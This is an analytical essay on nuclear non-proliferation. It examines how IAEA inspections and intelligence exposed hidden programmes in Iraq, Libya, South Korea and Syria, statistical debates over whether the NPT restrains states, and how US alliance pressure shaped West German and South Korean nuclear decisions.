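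Hymans (2014), reviewing a history of these inspections, concludes that inspectors and economic sanctions together eliminated Iraq's nuclear programme. Several governments did not believe it was gone. When inspectors returned in late 2002 after a four-year absence, they found no sign of a revived programme, but the United States invaded in March 2003, partly on the claim that one existed. Kelley says that much of the information governments supplied that winter repeated suspicions that inspectors had resolved a decade earlier.

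Iraqi behaviour added to the confusion. In a talk called *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer says the regime had far more trouble getting its own subordinates to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. From abroad, reluctant subordinates could easily look as if they had been ordered to hide weapons.

Iraq is therefore evidence both for and against inspections. Ordinary inspections missed a large programme for at least ten years. Inspectors later uncovered it, helped to dismantle it and correctly concluded that it was gone when major intelligence services thought otherwise. But those inspectors had almost unlimited access, which no government has accepted without first losing a war.

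### South Africa and Libya

South Africa built its bombs before it joined the NPT, so its programme does not contradict the claim about full safeguards. Under an older agreement, the IAEA inspected only a research reactor, a neighbouring laboratory for radioactive materials and the Koeberg power station. The weapons work took place elsewhere, and inspectors found no trace of it at those three facilities.

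In 1991 South Africa joined the treaty and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Observers correctly guessed its origin, but the government only confirmed in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Kelley counts seven devices. Inspectors had to confirm that none remained, although South Africa had already destroyed the weapons and most of the records.

The inspectors relied mainly on accounting. If the enrichment plant's output matches the remaining stock plus known uses, little uranium is unaccounted for that could be in a hidden bomb. Inspectors spent hundreds of person-days reconciling the figures, and about 30 more on the weapons themselves. South Africa granted every request for access but did not allow questions about its foreign suppliers or its missiles. By 1995 the IAEA had verified that South Africa's first inventory was correct, but it did not conclude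 until 2010 that the country had no undeclared nuclear material.

Libya accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1980. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told its Board of Governors in a 2004 *Introductory Statement* that Libya had secretly pursued uranium conversion and enrichment for many years. Intelligence services exposed the programme by watching the Pakistani-run Khan network, which was selling Libya centrifuges. In October 2003 Britain and other countries intercepted a shipment of parts, and in December Libya publicly gave up the programme. It then handed over nuclear weapon drawings that, according to Kelley, Western agencies had not known it had.

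The IAEA had little part in discovering Libya's programme. Safeguards had not been the main obstacle to it either, since Braut-Hegghammer describes a programme that failed repeatedly over three decades. After the disclosure, two weapons specialists visited about 20 facilities. They noticed that every site Libya had declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, but no government had briefed them on other places to look. Libya stopped fully cooperating soon after foreign sanctions were lifted and the United States and Britain agreed that it had made great progress.

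### South Korea's experiments

Inspectors did better in South Korea, at a site they already visited. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in wipe samples from shielded chambers at a research reactor in Seoul. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the particles did not match anything South Korea had declared. The technique was new, and the agency treated the result with caution. That caution was reasonable. Kelley describes false accusations against Iraq based on samples contaminated at the IAEA itself.

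The agency first asked South Korea about the particles in December 1999, and South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. New results in October 2003 confirmed the finding. In March 2004 South Korea acknowledged that scientists had dissolved irradiated uranium in 1982 to study how to separate plutonium from it. It had reported the material to the IAEA as a discarded, unirradiated fuel assembly.

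South Korea had also refused two IAEA requests, in December 2002 and April 2003, to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and inspectors entered the centre in March but were not allowed to take samples. In August, along with its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists there had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, which averaged 10 per cent uranium-235 and peaked at 77 per cent.

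By South Korea's account, the irradiated uranium contained only 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the IAEA's own estimate was of the same order of magnitude. South Korea said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge, and the IAEA found no larger programme behind the experiments. The case still shows that wipe samples can expose work that had ended fifteen years earlier and that nobody could have found by counting fuel assemblies, though South Korea took another six years to admit it.

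### The Syrian reactor

Syria began building a reactor at Al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor, in about 2001. Israel bombed it in September 2007. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) explains that Syria had disguised the building with extra walls and roof sections. Within seven weeks of the attack, Syria had removed equipment and buried the rest.

The IAEA received the allegation about the Syrian building only in 2008 and visited the site once, in June of that year. Its samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles and the building had been a non-nuclear military installation. The IAEA compared photographs from member states with commercial satellite images. It also traced the water pipes, which suited a reactor of about 25 megawatts. A reactor of that type and size can make roughly enough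 plutonium for one bomb a year.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It regretted that it had not received the information in time and that force was used before it could inspect the building. The Board then reported Syria for failing to meet its obligations (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*).

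The agency reached a firmer finding only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. Inspectors returned in August 2026, and ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported that the agency no longer qualified its conclusion. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been nearly complete, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). The new Syrian authorities also showed inspectors a second site, whose location the agency has not made public.

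### Who found what

The table lists the main cases. The last column gives the approximate time between the start of the hidden work and its exposure.

| Country | What it hid | Where | Who exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment and weapon design | Undeclared buildings and sites | War, then inspectors using foreign intelligence | 10 to 20 years |
| South Africa (before full safeguards) | Seven weapons and their uranium | Uninspected sites | Its own government | About 20 years |
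| Libya | Conversion, centrifuges and weapon drawings | Mostly undeclared sites | Intelligence services, then its own government | Over 20 years |
| South Korea, plutonium | Less than a gram | Declared reactor site | Inspectors | 15 years to the first trace |
| South Korea, lasers | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium | Research centre | Its own government, under the new protocol | 4 years |
| Syria | A reactor | Undeclared site | Israeli intelligence | About 6 years |
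| North Korea | Extra separated plutonium | Declared Yongbyon complex | Inspectors, helped by US satellite images | About 3 years |
| Iran | Enrichment and related work | Mostly undeclared sites | Exiled opposition group and intelligence services | About 18 years |

Inspectors made the first discovery in South Korea's plutonium case and in North Korea, both times by analysing samples from places they were already entitled to visit. They were not the first to find any of the large secret sites.

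Most of these failures came before the Additional Protocol applied in the country concerned. The protocol has a better record, but it rests on far fewer cases. According to Baker, Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol. Inspectors there found uranium particles at undeclared sites, but other governments had told them about at least some of those sites.

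### How intelligence reaches the inspectors

Governments may give the IAEA information by briefing its staff, showing them a photograph without leaving a copy, or lending them an expert who already knows what to look for. In the 1990s, Western intelligence officers in Bahrain briefed inspectors who were on their way into Iraq. Kelley recalls that some of the centrifuge specialists were looking for particular machines by serial number.

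The agency then has to check what it receives from governments, because they may be mistaken or may want to damage a rival. In Iraq, persistent rumours about a dam near Mosul led inspectors to bring in an American dam engineer, who found nothing suspicious. French military divers searched the Tigris for the water intakes of an alleged underground reactor that did not exist.

Sharing intelligence also puts its source at risk. An inspected government may infer from an inspector's precise question that it has a spy in a certain office, or that a satellite can see a certain door. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that fear of exposing sources often stops states from revealing violations they would like to make public. An international organisation can help if it can keep the information secret and act on it without revealing its source.

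The early inspections in Iraq gave intelligence services good reason to worry that information shared with inspectors would leak. The United States supplied maps drawn from secret satellite images and forbade inspectors to show them to the Iraqis. Kelley says that inspectors broke the rule immediately. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run much of Iraq's weapons programme, defected to Jordan, and UN officials brought an interpreter to question him. Kamel had the interpreter sent out, saying that the man worked for him.

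Carnegie and Carson examined new data on intelligence disclosures and the known proliferation cases. They find that member states shared more intelligence once the IAEA got better at protecting secrets, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The finding on sharing fits their argument closely. The fall in secret facilities is harder to attribute, because governments also tightened export controls and safeguards after 1991, and nobody can count the facilities that remain hidden.

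The IAEA also takes a risk, because if it depends on a few countries for tips, those countries gain influence over whom it investigates. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, recognises dangers for both the agencies that share intelligence and the organisation that receives it, but considers sharing critical to effective verification. Inspectors also complement intelligence services because, as Baker suggests, other governments are more likely to believe an IAEA finding than an accusation from a rival that will not show its evidence.

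Even if the IAEA protected secrets better, governments would not report every violation to it. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor before the IAEA had heard of it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson add that governments sometimes keep quiet to protect the treaty, because publicity makes cheating look common and may alarm the violator's neighbours. If so, some cheating that was detected is missing from the public list of cases.

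### Failure or deterrence?

Sceptics conclude that safeguards failed wherever they mattered. The Wisconsin Project argues that the IAEA would never have detected an Iraqi bomb, because every country that has built a bomb did so at undeclared sites. On this view, inspecting declared plants mostly reassures people about countries that are not cheating, and may provide cover for countries that cheat.

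The IAEA's own habits were part of the problem. In 1981 it published an article saying that it was "not the task of the Inspectorate to speculate about the intentions of States". Trevor Findlay's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (2022) examines how the organisation's culture may have contributed to its failure in Iraq, and how the agency has tried to change since. Reform also caused difficulties. In *Intel Inside* (2012), Hibbs complained that specialists had spent a decade redesigning the system without explaining it to outsiders, including the IAEA's member states.

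Defenders of safeguards draw the opposite lesson from the same pattern. If nobody builds bombs at declared sites, they argue, inspectors have closed the easiest route. A government with a civilian enrichment or reprocessing plant could otherwise take material from it. Under inspection, it has to build a second plant in secret, buy equipment through intermediaries and manage without open foreign help. This takes time and money and gives intelligence services more to notice.

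Iraq supports part of this argument, because secrecy delayed its programme without stopping it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer finds that the covert programme had to take a harder and slower technical route. But she attributes the change to the Israeli attack, not to inspectors, and Iraq was still close to a weapon ten years later.

Defenders also say that the risk of detection has stopped some attempts before they began. This is hard to test, because a plan that officials reject at a first meeting leaves no facility to discover. The best evidence would be minutes or memoranda in which officials decided against diverting nuclear material because inspectors would notice. Without such documents, historians could check whether governments stopped secret work when inspections became stricter. If they did, and their alliances, budgets and leaders had not changed, deterrence would be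 a plausible reason.

Concealment alone is weaker evidence. Syria's false walls suggest that its government feared discovery, but the walls would have been more useful for hiding the site from satellites and the Israeli air force than from inspectors, who had no plans to visit.

Direct archival proof that inspections deterred cheating remains scarce, and the fullest research using internal sources concerns Iraq. Iraq's handling of its reactor fuel is probably the best indirect evidence for deterrence. It spent years on costly enrichment projects and prepared to seize the fuel only after invading Kuwait, when it already faced sanctions and a possible war, so being caught by an inspector mattered much less. But the fuel held enough uranium for only about one bomb, so a government that wanted an arsenal might have left it alone even without inspections.

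South Korea is evidence on the other side. Seoul signed the Additional Protocol in June 1999, and that December the IAEA began asking about the plutonium particles. The laser scientists in Daejeon started enriching uranium the following month. If they acted without the government's knowledge, as Seoul maintains, they may not have known about the agency's questions, in which case the questions could not have deterred them.

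## Does the treaty restrain states, or do only willing states join?

Because there is so little archival evidence of deterrence, political scientists have tried to measure the NPT's overall effect by comparing states that joined with states that stayed out. Members have a much better nonproliferation record, but this could be a selection effect, in which states that didn't want nuclear weapons were more likely to join.

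According to CSIS, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation, not its cause. Scholars who agree with him say the treaty merely "screens" states, meaning that those that join would have behaved the same way without it. Its defenders say it constrains members, and through more than inspections. Companies that run nuclear power plants also have a reason to lobby for compliance, since a breach could disrupt their business.

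### Three kinds of member

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member, one of which is states that never wanted nuclear weapons. Joining gives these states access to peaceful nuclear technology and spares them criticism, without changing their plans. Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that even these states give something up, because no government knows what threats its successors will face.

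Other states were interested in nuclear weapons but joined reluctantly, because their allies pressed them, they wanted nuclear technology, or they feared becoming outcasts. Once they were members, inspections and the threat of sanctions or attack made a weapons programme too risky.

In a third group, the government that wants nuclear weapons is not the one that signed. Iran, for example, joined under the Shah, and the revolutionary government that took power in 1979 inherited the commitment. Such a government may find it hard to leave the treaty, because expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to countries that could stop it.

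The treaty restrains states in the second and third groups, but outsiders cannot reliably tell those states from the first group. A government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to pretend it doesn't, and other countries may wrongly suspect a government that has no such plans.

Comparing members with non-members does not show whether the treaty restrains states or only willing states join. Suppose none of the 100 states inside the treaty starts a weapons programme, while five of the 20 states outside it do. Perhaps none of the members ever wanted nuclear weapons, so the treaty prevented nothing. Or perhaps 20 of the members were as interested as the states outside. If a quarter of those 20 would have started a programme without the treaty, it prevented five. The statistics would be the same in both cases.

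Governments decide for themselves whether to join the treaty, so researchers cannot settle the question by assigning membership at random, as in a medical trial. CSIS therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a "fundamentally unidentified question", meaning that the available data could never isolate that effect.

### Thirteen studies and a closer comparison

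Researchers have nevertheless tried to allow for the differences they can observe, such as a country's wealth, alliances and rivals. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied 13 such studies, according to CSIS. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

This tally is weak evidence about whether the treaty works. The studies examined many of the same countries, so they are not 13 independent tests. A study with only a few weapons programmes in its data can easily miss a real effect. The six favourable results also do not refute the sceptics, who also expect members to show more restraint, but for a different reason.

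Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection problem directly in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. They treat each country in each year as a separate observation, so Brazil in 1980 and Brazil in 1981 are two "country-years". For each country-year, they use a statistical model to estimate how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given its observable characteristics. They then match country-years in which the country was a member with very similar ones in which it was not.

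Matching makes the comparison fairer by comparing states that stayed out of the treaty with similar members that had also looked likely to stay out. A small, safe country that was almost certain to join is a poor guide to what a state like Pakistan would have done inside the treaty.

Using the matched sample, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. They also find that members were less likely to acquire weapons. CSIS calls their analysis the most credible statistical answer so far.

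These yearly figures look small, but the gap becomes striking over a longer period. If the yearly chance *p* stayed the same for 30 years, and each year were independent of the others, the chance of pursuing weapons at least once would be:

**1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰**

This gives about 87 per cent outside the treaty and 29 per cent inside it.

Neither percentage is a forecast for a real country, because the risk varies enormously between countries and changes when a country gets a new government, loses an ally or sees a rival test a bomb. Suppose one member in ten has an 11.4 per cent chance of pursuing weapons each year and the other nine have none. The average is still 1.14 per cent, but after 30 years slightly under 10 per cent of the members would have pursued weapons, instead of the 29 per cent expected if every member had the same risk.

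The historical record is closer to the lower figure. *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow, counts nine states that had an active weapons programme while they were members at some point between 1968 and 2010. The treaty had 187 members in 2010, so that is about one in twenty.

### Few cases, uncertain dates and hidden intentions

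The data include so few weapons programmes that classifying one or two countries differently can change a result. Researchers disagree on how many treaty members have sought nuclear weapons. Kaplow counts nine, Baker seven and CSIS five. Of the three lists, only Kaplow's includes Romania and Taiwan.

The dates are uncertain too. For example, scholars who date Iraq's covert programme from 1981 instead of the 1970s count roughly a decade less cheating under the treaty.

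Membership is also a crude measure of what the treaty requires. Kaplow finds that only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 1995, although the treaty gives them 18 months to conclude one. By 2010, 87 per cent did. A statistical model that records only ratification treats a closely inspected country and an uninspected one as the same.

The most serious objection is that matching makes countries comparable only on things researchers can measure, which excludes a leader's private wish for a bomb. If that wish led some governments both to stay out of the treaty and to start a weapons programme, researchers using the model would wrongly attribute other governments' restraint to the treaty.

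Fuhrmann and Lupu ran sensitivity tests to see how strongly such an unmeasured factor would have to influence both joining the treaty and seeking weapons before the apparent benefit of membership disappeared. CSIS reports that the influence would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

The tests make it unlikely that a minor omission, such as a poor measure of wealth, explains the whole result. They do less to rule out states' intentions as the explanation, because intentions could easily have a large influence on both decisions. The gap between 6.65 and 1.14 per cent is therefore good evidence that the treaty restrained some states, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

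The treaty's effect may also have changed since 2000. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built statistical models using data from one period and tested how well they predicted proliferation in others. He found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over time, so an estimate based on the late twentieth century may not hold today.

### Do members restrain one another?

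Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) defends the treaty by explaining how it could influence governments even though it has few ways to punish them. In his account, governments are willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as enough other governments do the same. In 1962, the UN Secretary-General asked governments on what conditions they would give up the right to develop the bomb. Most of the 62 that replied said they would only if their neighbours did too.

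How much reassurance a government needs depends on its situation. A state with no serious enemies may comply however many others cheat, while one with a dangerous rival may insist on almost universal compliance. Neither can see inside other countries' secret laboratories, so at first both have to judge mainly by the strength of the inspections. Later, they can look at how members have behaved.

Governments become more confident that others are complying when years pass with few violations. If several members cheat, a nervous government may conclude that the treaty is failing and start its own weapons programme. Inspections therefore give honest members a reason to keep complying, as well as deterring and catching cheats.

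The chapter on membership in *Signing Away the Bomb* applies the same idea to the decision to join, using Australia and Switzerland as examples. Kaplow argues that signs of an effective treaty can attract states, because states are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons without assurance that others will do the same. Many scholars assume instead that demanding treaties attract fewer members.

Kaplow's *State Compliance* paper tests the theory on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. For each year, he takes the number of members seeking nuclear weapons and subtracts the number from three years earlier. A positive result means the treaty's record is getting worse. He then uses a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event, to see whether members were more likely to seek weapons when the record worsened.

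Each net increase of one violator over three years roughly doubled the odds that a given member was seeking nuclear weapons (the estimated coefficients were between 0.64 and 0.74). The result held after controlling for wealth, recent wars, nuclear-armed rivals and alliances.

Doubling the odds of seeking weapons makes little difference for most members, whose chances are close to zero. But for the few countries that resemble past violators, a change from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one went with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of seeking weapons.

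Another explanation is that governments react to a threatening neighbour and care little about the treaty. Kaplow therefore repeated the analysis, counting only violations outside a state's own region, and the result held. This check also avoids counting the same programme twice. In the main test, a country that starts a weapons programme adds one to the total number of violators, which could account for part of the correlation.

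Secrecy creates a further difficulty, because a government cannot respond to a programme it doesn't know about. Kaplow tested several assumptions about which states knew of other countries' programmes. In one version, states without a nuclear-armed ally were unaware of them for the first five years, and in another, poorer states were unaware for that long. Neither assumption changed his conclusion.

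Kaplow also finds that members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons when the treaty's compliance record was improving, but more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. He takes this as evidence that members respond to the record and non-members do not. This result is harder to accept than his others because, read literally, it means that membership makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons whenever others cheat. With only nine violators, several of which began their programmes in the 1970s, a coincidence of timing could produce the same pattern.

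The 1990s present a similar problem. No new country launched a weapons programme in that decade, and 51 countries joined the treaty. Kaplow sees this as success encouraging further success, but the Cold War had also just ended, and some of the new members had only recently become independent.

Japan is the main country example in Kaplow's chapter *Compliance*. His earlier paper describes secret commissions that studied a possible Japanese bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and into the early 1970s. Japan did not ratify the treaty until 1976. In 1994 and 1995, a defence review again decided against nuclear weapons and listed damage to the non-proliferation system among the drawbacks.

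That review supports the theory, since the officials considered how their own decision would affect other states' restraint. The earlier debate supports it less clearly. Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India, or a build-up of Chinese forces, could lead Japan to seek a bomb. India was not a member of the treaty, and the treaty permitted China's arsenal, so neither development would count as a violation in Kaplow's statistics. Japan also had American protection, which it concluded was a better choice than a bomb.

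### Uneven enforcement and nuclear latency

Kaplow does not claim that every part of the system restrains states. His chapter *Enforcement* (2022) finds that violators that belong to more of the treaty's related agreements are less likely to face severe punishment. Other governments may reasonably believe that a state with many commitments will correct its behaviour without harsh measures.

Kaplow (2015) argues that a state's choice of which agreements to join can show other governments what it wants, even if the treaties change nobody's behaviour. This weakens the sceptics' claim that a treaty is useless if it only separates willing states from unwilling ones. But a government planning to cheat could join several agreements to appear trustworthy, and other governments would reward it if they then treated it leniently. Visible leniency could also damage the confidence on which Kaplow's theory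 depends.

The book also finds that membership can encourage nuclear latency, since some of the peaceful technology that Article IV promises brings a state closer to a bomb. A 2014 study by Kaplow and Robert Brown of IAEA assistance since 1972, described on Kaplow's research page, found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. In Kaplow's paper on compliance, each additional fuel-cycle project multiplied the odds by 1.7 to 1.8.

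Brown and Kaplow suggest that IAEA assistance makes a weapons programme cheaper. But governments already interested in a bomb may be more likely to ask for assistance, so receiving it does not prove that the IAEA caused their ambition. Sceptics of the treaty's benefits raise the same selection problem when they argue that joining does not prove the treaty caused a state's restraint.

Latency also has political uses. In a 1974 memo, Japanese defence officials argued that if Japan were able to build a bomb, the United States would be inclined to offer it a stronger nuclear guarantee, for fear that proliferation would destabilise international relations. A government can gain this advantage without breaking the treaty. The number of nuclear-armed states might therefore stay low while more states become able to join them quickly.

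### Did pressure bring in the reluctant?

The selection problem may make the treaty look more effective than it is, but it could also make it look less effective. In the treaty's early years, the United States and the Soviet Union pressed their allies and clients to sign. Kaplow lists Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany among the American partners that were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons then, and all five joined.

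Bell (2023) counts persuading reluctant states to sign the treaty as one of the achievements of American policy. Rebecca Davis Gibbons goes further in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, arguing that so many states would not have joined without the efforts of successive US administrations.

If the superpowers pressed hardest on the states most likely to build a bomb, the treaty would have unusually many risky members. Suppose 100 willing members each have a 1 per cent chance of seeking nuclear weapons over some period. Another 20 join under pressure, and the treaty cuts their chance from 50 to 25 per cent. On average, six of the 120 members would seek weapons, or 5 per cent. If the states outside the treaty also had a 5 per cent chance, perhaps because most were small countries that nobody had tried to recruit, a simple comparison would show no benefit from membership, even though the treaty would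 have prevented five programmes.

This could help explain why seven of the 13 earlier studies found no clear effect, while Fuhrmann and Lupu found a large one after matching similar states. But the change in method could also have produced the difference for other reasons.

Kaplow's figures allow a rough test of the argument. If pressure brought in states that wanted nuclear weapons, members with a nuclear-armed ally should have been more likely to seek them than other members. In his models, their odds of doing so were at least ten times as high, even after he accounted for wars, rivals and wealth. The result is consistent with reluctant allies signing under pressure, but it rests on a handful of countries. Some of them may also have had an ally because they faced unusual danger, which could itself explain why they sought weapons.

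However, India, Israel and Pakistan, which could not be persuaded to join, were among the states most determined to build a bomb. Non-members may therefore have sought nuclear weapons more often than members for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

The bias in a simple comparison of members and non-members probably changed over time. In the early 1970s, many non-members had no nuclear plans, so the comparison could easily have understated the benefit of joining. By 2000, few states besides India, Israel and Pakistan remained outside the treaty, so the comparison would tend to exaggerate the benefit.

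Pressure also makes it harder to tell whether the treaty itself restrained states. The United States could threaten to withdraw protection or nuclear supplies from an ally, and that threat might have stopped a weapons programme whether or not the ally signed the treaty. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat the whole non-proliferation regime as collusion between the superpowers to restrain their allies. Yet CSIS notes that Argentina, Brazil, China and France joined only after the Cold War, when that collusion had ended.

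Cases where the United States pressured non-members can help separate the treaty's influence from that of American pressure. Bell describes American deals with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan that aimed to keep their arsenals out of public view. All three had acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, while South Korea and Taiwan, which had joined it, did not build any. But South Korea and Taiwan also depended heavily on American protection, which weakens the contrast as evidence for the treaty.

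## Did alliances and superpower pressure do the work?

A nuclear-armed ally such as the United States can discourage a state from building nuclear weapons in two ways. It can promise to defend the state, and this security guarantee may remove the state's need for its own weapons. It can also threaten to withdraw that protection, or other help, if the state tries to build a bomb.

These methods can work against each other. An ally has little reason to want a bomb while it trusts its protector, but talk of abandonment may persuade it that it needs one. The protector has to frighten its ally into stopping the programme without convincing it that the guarantee was always worthless.

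### Guarantees and their limits

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, explains why security guarantees are hard to get right. If the promise looks weak, the ally fears it will have to fight alone, but if it looks too strong, the ally may provoke its neighbours and drag its protector into a war. A written treaty doesn't solve this problem, because its wording is often vague and nobody can force a government to honour it.

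Allies therefore pay close attention to the soldiers the protector stations on their territory. These troops can fight an invader and make it harder for the protector to stay out of a war. Lanoszka expects an ally to become more interested in nuclear weapons when it sees a large troop withdrawal coming, even if the nuclear part of the guarantee hasn't changed.

Statistical studies disagree about how well security guarantees work. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine data on many countries with a case study of South Korea and conclude that guarantees make states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. But Lanoszka cites another analysis in which states with a nuclear-armed defender were about as likely as others to have a weapons programme.

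Simple counts also cast doubt on the effect of guarantees. According to Lanoszka, more than half of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States, and five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s. However, as with Kaplow's similar finding about NPT members, danger may explain these figures, because it can lead a state both to seek an alliance and to consider a bomb. It is more useful to compare what one country did when its guarantee became stronger or weaker.

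*How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a more convincing guarantee may not reassure an ally more. An ally that believes its protector's nuclear promise may also fear that the protector will use the weapons when the ally doesn't want them used. It may then limit the protector's role or build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear ones.

### When threats should work

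In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that protecting an ally may not be enough to keep it from acquiring nuclear weapons. He concludes from West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it militarily.

In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro try to explain when a protector can stop an ally from building nuclear weapons by threatening to abandon it. A state that starts a weapons programme becomes vulnerable, because its enemies may attack before the bomb is ready. A weak ally needs protection until then, so the threat can stop its programme. A strong ally could defend itself in the meantime, and the threat would only give it another reason to build, so the protector has to offer it better protection instead.

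Lanoszka is more doubtful that threats of abandonment work, since fear of abandonment is usually why the ally started its programme. He thinks a protector has more influence if the ally depends on it for money, trade or nuclear technology. Even then, he argues, an alliance is better at preventing a state's interest in nuclear weapons than at ending it.

### West Germany

West Germany promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. Its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, regarded the promise as binding only while circumstances stayed the same.

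President Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive armies, and in July 1956 *The New York Times* reported a plan to cut the US Army by a third. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wrote to the US secretary of state that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". West Germany then joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project after he returned to power in France in 1958.

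Lanoszka argues that fear of large troop cuts drove Adenauer's decision, though the cuts never came. The Soviet threat explains the timing less well, because Bonn and Moscow had restored diplomatic relations in 1955 and the Berlin crisis began only in late 1958.

The United States tried to satisfy West Germany with the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries. The fleet would have given West Germany a share in the alliance's nuclear forces without a bomb of its own. Britain and France disliked the plan, and the Soviet Union would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. By early 1965 the United States had quietly abandoned the plan. West Germany instead received a seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy but not decide it.

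Economic pressure had little success either. American troops spent so many dollars in West Germany that Washington asked Bonn to buy American arms in return, and hinted that the troops might leave if it refused. Bonn signed agreements and then fell behind on the payments. In the first year of the 1964 agreement it paid $267 million, though the two sides had expected it to pay $687 million by December. Since Washington could not collect these payments, it was unlikely to be able to dictate West Germany's nuclear policy through the same pressure.

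Gerzhoy relies heavily on a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat and an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger. Rostow warned that if West Germany refused the NPT and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might be destroyed. Gerzhoy argues that this put the Germans under unsustainable pressure to sign.

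Lanoszka replies that West Germany had already decided against building its own nuclear arsenal, so Rostow was threatening to punish it for something it didn't plan to do. Barzel left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty.

His successor, Willy Brandt, signed on 28 November 1969, soon after taking office. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and the Soviet bloc saw signing the treaty as a test of his sincerity. By then West Germany had also won concessions. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would help apply the IAEA's controls, and the treaty would run for an initial twenty-five years instead of indefinitely.

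Lanoszka makes a good case that no single American threat was decisive. But his evidence also shows that German leaders knew how much they needed the United States. Brandt warned that outside the treaty "we remain alone", and even Kiesinger conceded in 1969 that there was "nothing you can do against a superpower". Such dependence can restrain a government even without a threat.

### South Korea in the 1970s

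In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions in South Korea, reducing the force from about 61,000 to 40,000. President Park Chung-hee had sent soldiers to Vietnam, and his government had expected this to keep American troops in Korea. He called the decision a "profound shock". In August 1970 Vice-President Spiro Agnew said in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years. That month, Park's government set up the organisations that would oversee its nuclear weapons programme.

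The United States kept the same number of nuclear weapons in South Korea, so the withdrawal of soldiers seems to have been what damaged the guarantee. North Korea had also become more aggressive, and its commandos attacked Park's official residence in 1968. But Park did not start a weapons programme until American soldiers began to leave.

By 1972 the programme was called Project 890. South Korea arranged to obtain a French design for a reprocessing plant, Belgian facilities for making fuel, and a Canadian reactor that could produce weapons-grade plutonium. American officials discovered the programme in late 1974, when it was still at an early stage.

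The Ford administration threatened to stop financing South Korea's Kori 2 nuclear power station and other planned reactors. It also pressed the foreign suppliers, and France withdrew its help with the reprocessing plant. South Korea was vulnerable to this pressure because its industry was growing quickly, it imported more than half its energy, and the United States dominated the market for reactors and their fuel.

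President Ford combined this pressure with reassurance. He had told Park in November 1974 that the remaining troops would stay, and his administration later rejected Pentagon proposals to rearrange them. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975.

It is less clear whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. According to interviews conducted years later, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned in 1976 that the United States might review its entire relationship with South Korea. Lanoszka finds no document containing an explicit threat to abandon the country. He gives more weight to a note in which the British ambassador in Seoul recorded a conversation with his American colleague. The American said he had orders to tell Park that the United States would cut off economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea if the programme went ahead.

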